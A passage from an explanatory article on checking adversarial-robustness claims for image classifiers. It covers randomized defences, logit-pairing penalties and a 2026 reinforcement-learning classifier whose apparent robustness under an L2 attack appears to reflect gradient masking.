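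**Random components.** Against a classifier with a random component, the attack has to average many gradients at each step (expectation over transformation). Other parts of the test also need changes. Croce and Hein accepted a Square Attack step only if it improved the average loss over 20 runs of the classifier, and they measured accuracy over five runs. They left FAB out of three of the nine tests because it stops at the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the classifier can restore the right label. In the other six, FAB left accuracy at least 29 points higher than the cross-entropy attack did. The adapted ensemble of attacks lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of the nine tests, including a drop from 40.8% to 18.2% for one defence.

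**Logit pairing.** Masking can also occur when the gradient is neither zero nor random. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed several training penalties on the logits. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two different training images more alike, logit squeezing penalises large logits, and adversarial logit pairing makes an image's logits more like those of its adversarial version. Networks trained with these penalties did well against PGD.

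Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked these defences again with more steps, tuned step sizes and many random restarts. They concluded that clean pairing and squeezing had mainly made the attacker's optimisation harder and had not provided real robustness. Adversarial pairing appeared to provide some, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed.

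These penalties keep the logits small or similar, so a saturated softmax probably does not explain the apparent robustness. The loss surface made it hard for an attack to find adversarial inputs in a few steps from one starting point. An evaluator who only counted zero gradients or rescaled the logits could have missed this problem, so any adapted attack should include restarts and a range of step sizes.

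### The checks applied to a 2026 claim

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. Each network picked a label, sometimes at random, and received a reward of 1 if it was right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0, while a network of the same design with ordinary training kept 5.00%. The researchers attribute the difference to smaller gradients whose direction keeps changing.

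The fifth check already rules out 55.77% as a measure of robustness. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network with the same attack and budget reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Zou and colleagues report this result and conclude that the adversarial inputs still exist but are harder to find.

The sixth check shows that the L2 attack performed badly, since accuracy fell only from 71.17% to 55.77% as the budget grew from 0.5 to 7.0. Comparing the attack with the paper's L-infinity results makes the failure easier to measure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing each by at most ε gives an L2 distance of at most ε·√3072, or about 55.4ε. An L2 attack with that budget can therefore make every change allowed by the L-infinity budget, and should find at least as many adversarial inputs.

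| L-infinity budget | Largest L2 distance | Accuracy, L-infinity PGD | Accuracy, L2 PGD with a slightly larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 71.88% | 71.17% (0.5) |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.28% | 70.11% (1.0) |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.76% | 69.05% (2.0) |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.18% | 65.52% (3.5) |

In the last row, the L2 attack missed adversarial inputs for at least 61% of the test images. Repeated measurements in the paper also differ, perhaps because they come from different training runs, but only by several points.

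The L2 attack's results on undefended networks are also suspect. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy under the attack, and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, make these networks smoother. But adversarial training lowered the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy under the attack to 28.47%. A defence that works should not make a network easier to fool, so these accuracies probably reflect something other than robustness.

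The title's claim about gradient-based optimisation is also too broad. L-infinity PGD uses gradients, and it left the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy within 4 points of the ordinary network's at every budget. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the two networks with 16.71% and 15.42% accuracy. The paper gives the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without stating the norm. The budget was probably about 8/255, because these figures are very close to the L-infinity results at that size.

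An L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, so small gradients alone should not stop it. But attack code often sets a minimum for that divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and a gradient much shorter than the minimum then produces almost no movement. An L-infinity attack that steps by the gradient's sign would be unaffected, which would explain why the L2 attack failed and the L-infinity attack did not.

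This explanation would also fit another of the paper's results. All four six-layer networks were between 48% and 54% accurate on images that the L2 attack made using the reinforcement-learning network, which would be expected if about half of the images had hardly changed. The second and third checks could test the explanation directly by counting images with near-zero gradients and rerunning the L2 attack on rescaled logits.

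The paper's second claim, that reinforcement learning adds to adversarial training, is better supported. The columns of its AutoAttack table appear to be cumulative, so the last one probably gives the result for the whole ensemble of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combined method kept 32.41% accuracy, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The advantage was about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the training data and ordinary training for 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for these networks to future work, so nobody has run the seventh check on the combined method.
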